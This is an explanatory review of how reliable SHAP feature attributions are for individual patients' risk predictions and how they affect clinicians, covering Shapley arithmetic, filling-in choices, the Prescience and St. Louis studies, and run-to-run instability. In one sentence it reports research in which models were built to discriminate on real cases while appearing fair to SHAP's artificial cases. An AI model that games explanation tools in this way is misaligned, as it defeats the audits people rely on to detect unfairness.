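# How reliable SHAP explanations are for single patients, and how they affect clinicians' judgement

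## What a SHAP explanation says about one patient

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model. In medicine, it takes the risk that a model has computed for one patient and divides it among the items in that patient's record, assigning some percentage points to age, for example, and some to a blood test. Researchers publish these breakdowns alongside models for sepsis, cancer, kidney disease and death in intensive care. The usual argument for them is that doctors can better judge how far to trust a prediction if they can see what drove it. This argument holds only if the breakdown is a dependable account of the prediction for that patient, and if seeing it improves the doctor's judgement rather than only raising their confidence.

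A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into an estimate, usually the probability of an event such as death before discharge or a complication after surgery. Its inputs, such as age, lactate and blood pressure, are called features. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then apply it to new ones. Some models are short sums that a doctor could check by hand. Many recent ones are ensembles of decision trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small branching flow charts, so nobody can see the reasons for one patient's result by reading the model. SHAP computes an explanation from how the trained model's output responds to different inputs, without changing the model.

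### Shapley's rule and the SHAP formula

The arithmetic behind SHAP comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to value a player's position in a game where players gain by cooperating. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a central concept in game theory, with applications in economics and politics. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. One employee's share is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues already at work.

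Shapley showed that only one such rule satisfies three axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives this version of them: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each (additivity). Kumar and colleagues cite game theorists who found additivity convenient but much less innocuous than the other axioms. It causes problems for models whose features interact, as the example below shows.

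Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, carried the rule over to predictions. The features become the players, and the payoff is the model's output for one patient. They considered every explanation that takes the form of a sum, with one term per feature, and proved that only Shapley's shares meet three conditions: the terms add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The formula is

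$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $F$ is the full set of features, and $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. $|F|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of features in each. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have this patient's values and the others are treated as unknown, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the group. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. The sum is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added, over all possible orders.

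When every feature is unknown, the output is the baseline, which is the model's average prediction over some reference group of patients (choose another group and every SHAP value can change). The steps from there to the patient's own prediction have to add up, which gives the identity that makes SHAP attractive:

prediction = baseline + sum of the SHAP values

### A patient with two features

A hypothetical model uses two features, lactate and blood pressure, and predicts a 10% risk of death on average. Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissue is short of oxygen. Given only one patient's high lactate, the model predicts 18%. Given only the same patient's low blood pressure, it predicts 14%. Given both, it predicts 40%. The two features can be added in two orders, and SHAP gives each order a weight of one half.

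| Order of entry | Points lactate adds | Points blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then pressure | 18 − 10 = 8 | 40 − 18 = 22 |
| Pressure, then lactate | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average, the SHAP value | (8 + 26)/2 = 17 | (4 + 22)/2 = 13 |

The baseline of 10 and the SHAP values of 17 for lactate and 13 for blood pressure add up to the prediction of 40. Of the 30-point rise above the baseline, lactate alone adds 8 points and blood pressure alone adds 4. The other 18 points, most of the rise, appear only when the two findings occur together. In each order, the feature that enters second is credited with all 18, so averaging the two orders gives each feature 9, for totals of 17 and 13. The even split follows from Shapley's rule, not from anything about the patient.

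An additive model, whose output is a sum of separate effects with no interactions, could produce the same SHAP values. If high lactate always adds 17 percentage points to the 10% baseline and low pressure always adds 13, the prediction is 40% and the SHAP values are 17 and 13, as before. No one could tell from these values which model was in use. But if the doctor removed the lactate result because it was unusable, the additive model's output would fall to 23% and the interacting model's to 14%.

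Kumar and colleagues give an extreme example of this: a model that multiplies its features together, where every feature is independent of the others and averages zero. The output then comes entirely from interactions between features, and SHAP gives each feature an equal share of it, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

### The chart on the screen

Clinicians rarely see this algebra. They usually see a bar chart for the patient, with a row for each feature and the longest bars at the top. The bars are commonly red where a feature raises the prediction and blue where it lowers it. In the "waterfall" version, they run end to end from the baseline to the prediction. For the invented patient, a lactate bar would run from 10 to 27 and a pressure bar from 27 to 40. The 27 only marks where the two bars meet. The model's output given lactate alone was 18%, though a reader could easily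 mistake the 27 for that risk. Real models have many more features, and software often computes the values in log-odds, a stretched version of probability, so the numbers beside the bars may not be percentage points.

Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP. They liked the bars and colours because they could take in the chart quickly. Several were puzzled by the axis labels and units until someone explained them, and one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Participants also asked for reference lines marking normal ranges, which is sensible because the length of a bar depends on the model and the baseline and does not show whether a reading is medically abnormal.

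Many published SHAP charts describe a whole cohort rather than a single patient. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* distinguishes this population-level use of SHAP, which ranks features across the cohort, from its use on an individual. The cohort ranking pools many individual explanations, so lactate can rank first and still contribute almost nothing to the prediction for a particular patient.

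### Sampling and exact algorithms

The formula includes every possible group of features, and each added feature doubles the number of groups. Twenty features give 1,048,576 groups, and hospital models often have more than twenty features. Software therefore calculates SHAP values in one of two ways.

Sampling estimators try only some of the feature groups. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, draws groups at random, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Other estimators add the features in random orders and average the change each one makes to the model's output. Sampling estimators need only the model's outputs, so they work on any kind of model. Chen and colleagues describe their results as generally correct on average but different from run to run, with an error that shrinks as the number of samples grows.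 The estimates can also take longer to settle when there are more features, as they did when Chen and colleagues added 100 features with no effect on the model to a diabetes dataset of ten features.

For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithms are faster because they use the structure of the trees instead of sampling. Interventional TreeSHAP gives exact values for a given set of reference patients. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the number of training patients that went down each branch as a stand-in for the missing information. It has no randomness either, but it only approximates its target. A paper that reports "SHAP values" for a tree model may therefore mean either of two quantities, which can differ for the same patient even when the software works correctly. Even exact values depend on choices made before the calculation, such as the set of reference patients. Sarpong and Commey (2026)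 survey this family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method for dividing up a prediction depends on such assumptions, which they want papers to report.

### Filling in the unknown

How to treat a feature as unknown is the choice with the largest consequences. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the software has to fill one in. The independent approach, also called "marginal" or "interventional", copies the missing values from randomly chosen reference patients, regardless of the known values. The conditional approach, also called "observational", uses values that fit the known ones.

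Independent and conditional filling give different results for the invented patient. Suppose for simplicity that blood pressure is either low or normal, and that with this patient's lactate the model's output is 40% if pressure is low and 15% if it is normal. If 12% of the reference patients have low pressure, independent filling gives 0.12 × 40 + 0.88 × 15 = 18%, the figure used above. But people with high lactate are often in shock, and perhaps 60% of them have low pressure. Conditional filling then gives 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 15 = 30%. This raises lactate's first step from 8 points to 20, although the model and the patient are the same. The figure for pressure alone would rise too, so the final split might change much less than lactate's first step.

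Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in clinical data. Blood pressure is correlated with lactate, weight with body mass index, and one marker of kidney function with another.

With such correlated features, filling in values independently produces patients who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues use a model in which one feature is the product of two others. A medical equivalent would be a record that combines one patient's height and weight with another patient's body mass index. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the problem for two correlated features, and some of the filled-in cases fall well outside the model's training data. The model's output for such cases is unreliable, but it is still included in the average. The artificial cases can also be used to manipulate explanations. Kumar and colleagues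 describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

Conditional filling keeps the patients realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model built without body mass index, for which conditional SHAP values still rated body mass index highly because it correlates with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure. Conditional filling is also hard to compute. If the known height is 5.879 feet, hardly anyone in the dataset will match it, so the analyst needs a second model to estimate which values of the other features usually accompany that height. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and offered feature independence as a simplifying assumption, and much practical software assumes independence.

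Correlation also makes the division of credit depend on how the data are recorded, as Kumar and colleagues prove for duplicated features. Suppose the invented patient's record contains lactate twice, under two names, and the percentages in the example are conditional averages. Either copy alone gives 18%, both copies together still give 18%, and either one plus low pressure gives 40%. Averaging over the six orders in which the three features can enter gives 7 points to each copy of lactate and 16 to blood pressure. Pressure now has the longest bar, where lactate had it before, and the two lactate bars total 14 points instead of 17, although the prediction is still 40%. With independent filling, if the trees used only one of the copies, that copy would keep all 17 points, the other would get zero, and pressure would stay at 13. Chance during training may determine which copy the trees use.

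Researchers disagree about which approach is right. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that it depends on the purpose. For applicants who wanted to know why a model produced its decision, acting on the values from independent filling changed the output more effectively. For a biological dataset, where the aim was to discover which features really mattered, conditional filling recovered more of them when the model was sparse. A clinician looking at one patient may well want to know both what the program used and what is going on with the illness, but one bar chart cannot reliably show both.

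### What the bars leave out

SHAP values describe a model's calculation, though readers can mistake them for a description of the disease. Chen and colleagues explain that independent filling changes the numbers entered into the model without changing what those numbers measure. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that the data satisfy even more rarely. *Ten key considerations* describes a model built on 52,554 intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the most influential predictors. A large SHAP value for sedation could reflect only that doctors sedate very sick patients, and would not be a reason to stop the drug.

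A positive bar does not mean that a higher reading would raise the model's output further. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-feature model whose output peaks at a reading of 1. Someone with that reading gets a SHAP value of +2, but any change in the reading lowers the output.

The chart also doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because the bars add up for any output. If the laboratory swapped two samples and the lactate result belongs to another patient, the chart will still show 17 points for lactate. Kumar and colleagues report that a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. They also describe a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Clinicians have less training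 in the method and less time, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

Both figures also depend on which patients the developers used to train the model. With a slightly different set, the 40% might have been 30% or 50%, and the 17 points might have been 12. A standard SHAP bar doesn't show this uncertainty. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend adding confidence intervals to individual SHAP values by repeating the analysis on resampled data. They consider the problem worst for rare outcomes, where adding or removing a few patients can change the results.

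### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, while plausibility is how well it fits what a clinician already expects. A chart that ranks lactate first looks right to intensive care doctors, whether or not the model depended much on lactate. A faithful chart of a bad model might look absurd, for example by ranking the ward number first, but it would be especially useful because it would expose the model's fault.

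Clinicians can judge on sight whether an explanation is plausible, but they need access to the model to check whether it is faithful, so they tend to approve of explanations that seem plausible. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a clinician whose chart put the heart-failure marker NT-proBNP first said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Kumar and colleagues describe a corporate example in which project managers took a list of important features as proof that a model was useful because some of the features matched their intuition. When others did not match, a data scientist explained that models use complex mathematics and can find things people don't know, reasoning under which no list could have counted as evidence against the model.

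There is no single answer to whether SHAP is faithful. An exact algorithm returns the correct averages once an analyst has chosen the reference group and the method of filling in omitted features. But models that work differently can have the same averages, as the interacting and additive models above did.

### Four separate questions

A hospital that wants to know whether it can rely on the SHAP chart for the invented patient could check at least four things. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

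Rerunning a SHAP explanation on the same model and patient may give different SHAP values if the software samples feature groups or draws a fresh background sample (the reference patients whose values replace those of the features left out). *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this explanation multiplicity. An exact tree algorithm with a fixed background sample gives the same values every time, simply because it contains no randomness.

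Retraining the model on similar patients, or on the same patients with another random seed, may change this patient's predicted risk, which is called prediction instability. Even if the risk stays the same, the credit SHAP assigns can shift, for instance from one copy of the lactate result to the other. Hwang and colleagues compare the variation from retraining with the variation from rerunning SHAP by changing either the training seed or the background sample seed, one at a time.

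An explanation has local stability if very similar patients receive similar SHAP values from one fixed model. To test this, one can change a patient's data slightly, for example by raising lactate from 4.0 to 4.1, and recompute the SHAP values. A large change in the values is hard to interpret because the predictions of tree models can jump at thresholds. If one of the trees splits at 4.05, a faithful explanation should jump too, so the fault, if there is one, may lie in the model.

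To test whether the chart improves clinicians' judgement, researchers have to show them cases with and without the explanation. Some of the predictions have to be wrong, since the main worry is over-reliance, which means following the model when one's own judgement would have been better. Measuring how far clinicians move towards the model's estimate (their "weight of advice") is not enough, because moving helps only when that estimate is closer to the truth than their own. Computational stability cannot replace this test either. A chart with the same bars for every patient would be useless even though it stayed the same after any rerun, retraining or change in lactate.

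### Common in papers, seldom tested on clinicians

SHAP is now nearly the default for models built on tabular health records. *Clinical XAI* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2026) reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that SHAP with tree ensembles was the most popular combination for such data. Yang and Liu found the same in oncology. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 22 of the reviewed studies, about a third, used a dedicated explanation method, and 21 of those used SHAP, with a marked increase in 2025. However, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 16 of 169 studies reported any approach to explanation, and seven of those used SHAP.

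Tests with clinicians are much rarer. Mesinovic and Zhu found that only a minority of papers reported validation involving clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models in intensive care, counted 64 studies that included some form of explanation, most often SHAP. Most of these ranked features for the whole cohort, and few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, which covers intensive care patients with atrial fibrillation, acknowledges that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the SHAP output.

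There are fewer user studies than a first search suggests. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) narrowed thousands of records to 274 healthcare papers that looked like evaluations with users. On closer reading, 84 contained no user study, another 39 had not evaluated the explanation, and 82 met all the criteria. Because the reviewers searched specifically for user studies, the proportion of clinical papers in general that contain one is presumably much lower.

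*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied stricter criteria and included 31 evaluations. More than 80% of them tested methods that, like SHAP, explain a model after training, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence but often added to mental workload. Higher trust is good only if the prediction is trustworthy, and a trust questionnaire cannot show whether it is.

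Some of the tests are very small. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians from one institution rate SHAP explanations on seven items. Average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The highest was for how well the feature rankings fitted clinical experience, which is again a measure of plausibility. The paper cautions that the ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

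## Low oxygen during surgery: an early clinical test of SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who invented SHAP, made one of the early attempts to measure what it does for clinicians. They worked with anaesthetists in Seattle on Prescience, a program that predicted low blood oxygen during surgery and displayed the factors behind each prediction. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) described it in a preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in October 2018. In a University of Washington press release (2018), Lee recalled that the anaesthetists were not satisfied with a bare prediction: "We want to know why."

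Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can damage the heart and brain and makes infection more likely. A sensor on the patient's skin tracks oxygen saturation throughout an operation, but it detects a fall only after it has begun. Prescience was designed to warn of a fall a few minutes in advance.

### Fifty thousand operations

The researchers collected records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between 2012 and 2014. The records contained minute-by-minute readings from patient monitors and anaesthesia machines, along with drugs, fluids, laboratory results, written notes, and basic facts such as age and weight.

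They built two models from these, both ensembles of decision trees. The first used only what staff knew before the operation and predicted whether saturation would drop to 92% or lower at any point during it. The second ran during surgery and predicted whether such a drop would come within the next five minutes. They trained it on about eight million time points, using 3,905 features, many of which summarized the same signal over different spans of time. The second model clearly beat the simpler methods the researchers tried, but the first did only slightly better than a linear model, which would have been much easier to understand without SHAP.

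Thousands of bars would be too many to read, so the researchers treated all the summaries of one signal as a single player in Shapley's game. They filled in unknown features independently, using 20 typical records to represent the whole dataset, and tried a sample of feature groups rather than all of them. Each explanation took less than five seconds. To check the results, they replaced one signal at a time with values from other patients and measured how much the model's output changed. These changes tracked the SHAP values closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match) and somewhat less closely for the oxygen setting (0.81). This is some evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, although both calculations fill in values in much the same way and so share that method's faults.

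### One patient's explanation

Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the display with a 57-year-old who had liver cancer, hepatitis C and a body mass index of 34. The screen put the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes at 2.4 times the typical level. Purple marked what raised the risk and green what lowered it:

- high body mass index: × 1.9
- low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath): × 1.4
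- normal pulse: × 0.75
- all other factors together: × 1.2

The contributions multiply because the software computed them in log-odds, where they add. The SHAP values behind the four multipliers are roughly 0.64, 0.34, −0.29 and 0.18, which sum to 0.87. Raising *e* to that power gives 2.4. An anaesthetist would still need to know the typical risk to use this figure. If it were 1%, this patient's risk would be about 2.4%.

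A second example follows one operation for an hour. The predicted risk jumps, and the chart attributes most of the jump to a fall in tidal volume, with smaller contributions from features such as height and weight. Below the current explanation, the display shows how each factor's contribution has changed over the hour, so the anaesthetist can distinguish a lasting risk such as weight from a recent change. The patient later developed hypoxaemia. But the researchers chose the example, and one correct warning doesn't show that the fall in tidal volume caused the hypoxaemia.

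### Five anaesthetists and replayed operations

The researchers replayed recorded operations on a website to five practising anaesthetists. Each judged 198 cases before surgery and 523 moments during it, using a slider to rate how far the risk was above or below normal. They saw only the patient's data in about half of the cases, and also saw Prescience's risk estimate and its explanation in the rest. Three anaesthetists had this help on one set of cases and two had it on the other, so nobody judged the same case both with and without it.

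At these moments during surgery, low oxygen was hard to predict because saturation had held at 95% or more for the previous ten minutes. It then either fell to the hypoxaemic range within five minutes or stayed high for another ten.

The paper measures accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the doctor rated a randomly chosen case that led to hypoxaemia as riskier than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

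| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time during surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both gains are large, with p-values below 0.0001. However, the researchers calculated those p-values by resampling the cases, not the doctors, so they are weak evidence that another five anaesthetists would have gained as much. The published author credits suggest that the participants also helped write the paper. They worked from recordings, without a patient to examine or anything else to attend to. The researchers chose the moments during surgery so that about a third preceded a fall in oxygen. AUC doesn't depend on that share, but the number of false alarms for each correct one does, and it would be higher in an operating theatre where falls are rarer.

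The paper's best-known figure is an extrapolation from this test. Lundberg and colleagues assumed that anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic episodes, and estimated that they might anticipate 30% with Prescience, or 2.4 million more a year in the United States. In its press release, the University of Washington said doctors could "anticipate and prevent" these 2.4 million cases, although nobody in the test had tried to prevent any. The university also acknowledged that Prescience was not ready for operating rooms.

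### The missing comparison

The anaesthetists received the risk estimate and the explanation together or not at all. No group saw the estimate by itself, so the gain in accuracy is a sum of two parts that the experiment could not separate:

total gain = gain from seeing the score + further change from seeing the explanation

For predictions made before surgery, the doctors' total gain was 0.16, from 0.60 to 0.76, but the published results don't show how much of it came from the score and how much from the explanation. If the score alone had raised them to 0.70, the explanation would have added 0.06, whereas if the score alone had raised them to 0.80, the explanation would have lowered their performance by 0.04.

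The second one deserves to be taken seriously because Prescience alone was more accurate than the anaesthetists who used it. A participant who ignored the coloured bars and copied the number onto the slider would have scored 0.83, better than the doctors did with the whole display. According to the paper, when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have stopped them from moving further from the estimate, or a bar that looked implausible may have given them a reason to reject a good prediction. Only a comparison with a group shown the score without an explanation could have settled this, and the later experiments on intensive care triage and sepsis prescribing include such a group.

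In *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2022) built a model at the same university to predict low blood pressure in the recovery room. Nine anaesthetists who were not investigators on the study each judged 192 recorded cases. They first estimated the risk themselves, then saw the model's risk score with its top five SHAP features and revised their estimate. Their AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone reached 0.82. Because they saw the score and the SHAP features together, the score may again account for all of the gain.

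The interviews are more informative about the explanations. When participants disagreed with the model, the feature list did not help them work out who was right. One said that studying the listed factors "still did not get me closer to confidence one way or the other". This is disappointing because the list is mainly meant to help doctors judge surprising predictions.

A much larger trial had a less encouraging outcome. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for this trial at a hospital in St. Louis, where clinicians review operations in progress from a remote control room. Some reviews, chosen at random, came with a display of the patient's predicted risks of death and kidney injury, the features that contributed most, and their Shapley values. The display left out confidence intervals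 because most clinicians in the focus groups said these would be overwhelming.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. Clinicians with the display agreed with the models much more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement was 0.62 without the display and 0.75 with it for death, and 0.54 without and 0.79 with it for kidney injury. Clinicians' accuracy in predicting death was nearly the same (an AUC of 0.780 without the display and 0.793 with it). Their accuracy for kidney injury was higher with the display (0.734, compared with 0.688 without it), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

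*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* attributes this to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. That may be part of the reason, but it is hard to reconcile with such a large rise in agreement. The trial also does not rule out a useful benefit, because the confidence intervals for both outcomes extend beyond an AUC difference of 0.07, which Fritz and colleagues had set as the smallest that would matter in practice. Clinicians again saw the score and the Shapley values together, so we cannot attribute the weak result to the explanation, just as we could not attribute the gain in Seattle to it.

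### Factors a doctor can change

Prescience's designers also argued that explanations could help even without improving predictions, by showing anaesthetists which risk factors they could change. An anaesthetist cannot change a patient's age but can adjust the ventilator, the oxygen and the drugs. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that 20% of the risk prediction came from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control, and inferred that a large portion of the predicted events might be preventable. Their co-author Monica Vavilala said in the press release that knowing the "one aspect that's causing the problem" would let doctors deal with it first.

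But a contribution to a prediction is not the effect of a treatment, which is the difference between a patient's outcome with the treatment and the outcome the same patient would have had without it. The two can even have opposite signs, as an invented example with oxygen shows.

Suppose anaesthetists give a high concentration of oxygen to frail patients and a low one to healthy patients, and treat equal numbers of each. Of these, 20% of the frail patients and 5% of the healthy ones develop hypoxaemia. A model that sees only the oxygen setting has a baseline of 12.5% and predicts 20% for anyone on high oxygen, so high oxygen gets a SHAP value of +7.5 percentage points. Now suppose high oxygen actually halves every patient's risk. If an anaesthetist responds to this SHAP value by turning down a frail patient's oxygen, the model's prediction falls to 5% while the patient's real risk doubles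 to 40%, even though the explanation described the model accurately throughout.

Something like this may have happened in Prescience. Its predicted risk rose when the oxygen concentration was low, as expected, but also when it was high. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that the second rise could reflect differences between patients that the data had not captured. They were more willing to take the first rise at face value, and wrote that the routine practice of giving about 30% oxygen might be harmful. They may well be right, since low oxygen can obviously lead to hypoxaemia. But they needed physiology to judge which rise was more believable, and could not have done so from the model's output alone.

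Other features raise the same difficulty. Which of the two hospitals a patient was in strongly influenced the predictions made before surgery, apparently because one was a major trauma centre, but transferring a patient to the other hospital would not remove their injuries. Low exhaled carbon dioxide also raised the predicted risk, but it could be a sign of chronic lung disease or of a ventilator working too fast. Even the fall in tidal volume, the paper's most persuasive example, does not show which remedy is needed. One anaesthetist surveyed for the study listed a mucus plug and a kinked tube among the causes of hypoxaemia. Either might reduce tidal volume, and each needs a different response. The bar can still be useful as a prompt to check the breathing circuit, if not as a guide to treatment.

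The records also reflected what anaesthetists had done. If they always respond quickly to some danger sign, patients with that sign will tend to do well, and a model may learn that the sign is harmless. Lundberg and colleagues noted that Prescience therefore predicted hypoxaemia under standard care, not what would happen if nobody intervened. They hoped that explanations would help anaesthetists notice when a prediction depended on their own actions, but did not test this.

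Lundberg later co-wrote *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* with Dillon, LaRiviere and others. The paper warns against the tempting assumption that tools like SHAP show decision-makers which features to change.

### No trial of the explanation by 2026

Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed research published from January 2018 to March 2026. They found that SHAP was widely used to explain predictions of low blood pressure, lung complications, nausea and other problems. They found no prospective trial that compared a model plus explanation with the same model alone on patients' outcomes around surgery. Their search was targeted rather than exhaustive, so they could have missed one, but neither the Seattle nor the St. Louis study made that comparison.

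In their review, Wang and colleagues accept that a device can be useful without explaining its output. Anaesthetists have long used the bispectral index, a score of anaesthetic depth computed from brain waves by an undisclosed method, because trials supported it. In randomised trials, a proprietary system that predicts low blood pressure reduced the time patients spent with it, although the system doesn't show which features drive its alerts. Wang and colleagues also argue that such secrecy has drawbacks, because doctors had to discover the bispectral index's failures one by one.

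Wang and colleagues propose a trial that would randomise patients to standard assessment, a model's prediction alone, or the prediction with an explanation. It would count complications and record whether doctors changed high-risk patients' dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic that can lower blood pressure.

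## One patient, one model, repeated SHAP runs

SHAP may explain the same patient's prediction differently when it is run again. Hwang and colleagues ran the same SHAP procedure repeatedly on the same trained model and the same person, then compared the results. In their most striking case, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One SHAP run attributed this mainly to the amount of the loan, its length and the applicant's existing credits. Another attributed the same prediction mainly to savings, the checking account and credit history.

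If a hospital's system recalculated the SHAP chart each time a doctor opened a patient's record, the doctor could reopen the same record and find different features at the top.

### One seed for the model, one for the explanation

Programs make their random choices from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed normally reproduces the same choices. Hwang and colleagues changed either the seed for the background sample or the seed for training the model, and kept the other fixed. They used five seeds each time, which gives five explanations per person and ten pairs to compare.

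Each background sample had 100 rows of training data, a size that the software's tutorials often use. The official SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000.

One of the four main datasets is medical, and the others hold credit or income records. The medical dataset covers 392 women of Pima heritage, and the models predict diabetes from eight features, including glucose, body mass index and age. The researchers trained the models on data from 313 of the women and explained the predictions for the other 79. They used five types of model, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. FT-Transformer had the highest rates of disagreement over the top three features, and the results below are for that model unless stated otherwise.

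The main estimator was Kernel SHAP, which can add randomness when it tries only some groups of features. But eight features form only 256 groups, and the software was allowed enough evaluations to try them all. Differences between the diabetes runs therefore come almost entirely from which 100 women were in the background sample.

### Small changes that reorder the chart

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations in several ways. One is the ordinary distance between two sets of SHAP values:

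$$d=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi'_i$ are the SHAP values of feature $i$ in the two runs. Another measure compares only the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values. The two measures can give conflicting results, as the example of an invented patient with four features shows. The SHAP values are in percentage points.

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
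| Lactate | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Blood pressure | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Age | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Heart rate | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The distance is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.47 points, which is small compared with any of the bars, but heart rate has replaced age in the top three. The two lists share two of their four distinct features, so their overlap, which ignores order, is 2/4 = 0.5. It would be 1/5 = 0.2 if they shared only one feature, and 0 if they shared none.

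The researchers then counted the pairs of runs whose disagreement exceeded a threshold, which they derived from randomly generated explanations. By the distance measure, the share of pairs over the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model they showed, a result they call an "illusion of stability". The share was often a quarter or more by the top-three measure.

They are right that distance can hide a change of order, but much of the contrast between the two measures comes from their thresholds. The top-three threshold was so low that replacing a single feature exceeded it. The distance threshold comes from dividing 40 percentage points of credit among the features at random, and their formula puts it at about 12 points for eight features. Two explanations could therefore differ by 10 points and count as stable on distance, while the 0.4-point change in heart rate's credit above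 would count as disagreement on the top three. The top-three percentages are best read simply as how often the list changed.

### Results on medical data

On the diabetes data, the top three features changed in 30% of pairs, so a doctor who read them as "the reasons" would often have got a different list from another run. This matters less when the third and fourth features are nearly tied, because swapping them is harmless as long as nobody treats third place as special. The leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs, though for nine of the 79 women, at least one of the five runs put a different feature first.

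On these data, Hwang and colleagues also tried conditional filling, which replaces missing values with ones that fit the known values. Averaged over two neural networks, the top three features stayed the same in 84% of pairs, compared with 77% under independent filling. The two estimators had different settings, so the improvement may not be due to conditional filling.

Hospital models usually have more than eight features, and the problem is worse in the examples with more. Hwang and colleagues tested a dataset on heart-rhythm disorders with 420 patients and 278 features, limiting each explanation to ten features. The top three changed in 78 to 84% of pairs, and the leading feature in 34 to 38%. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) explained predictions of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer from a model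 with 79 inputs. They ran Kernel SHAP five times, with a new background of 30 patients each time. The average overlap between top-ten lists was 0.43, or about six shared features out of ten.

Neither result shows that extra features alone cause the instability, because the software could try only a tiny fraction of possible feature groups in both cases, and 30 patients is a very small background sample. But hospitals with large models and limited computing time face much the same conditions.

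### Credit data and confident predictions

Of the four main datasets, *Give Me Some Credit* showed the most disagreement between runs. It has ten features for each of 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on their payments. The top three features changed in 49% of pairs of runs, and the top feature changed in 42.9%. For about two-thirds of borrowers, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. A newer method, which picks 100 rows to mirror the whole dataset as closely as possible, reduced the 42.9% only to 32.0%.

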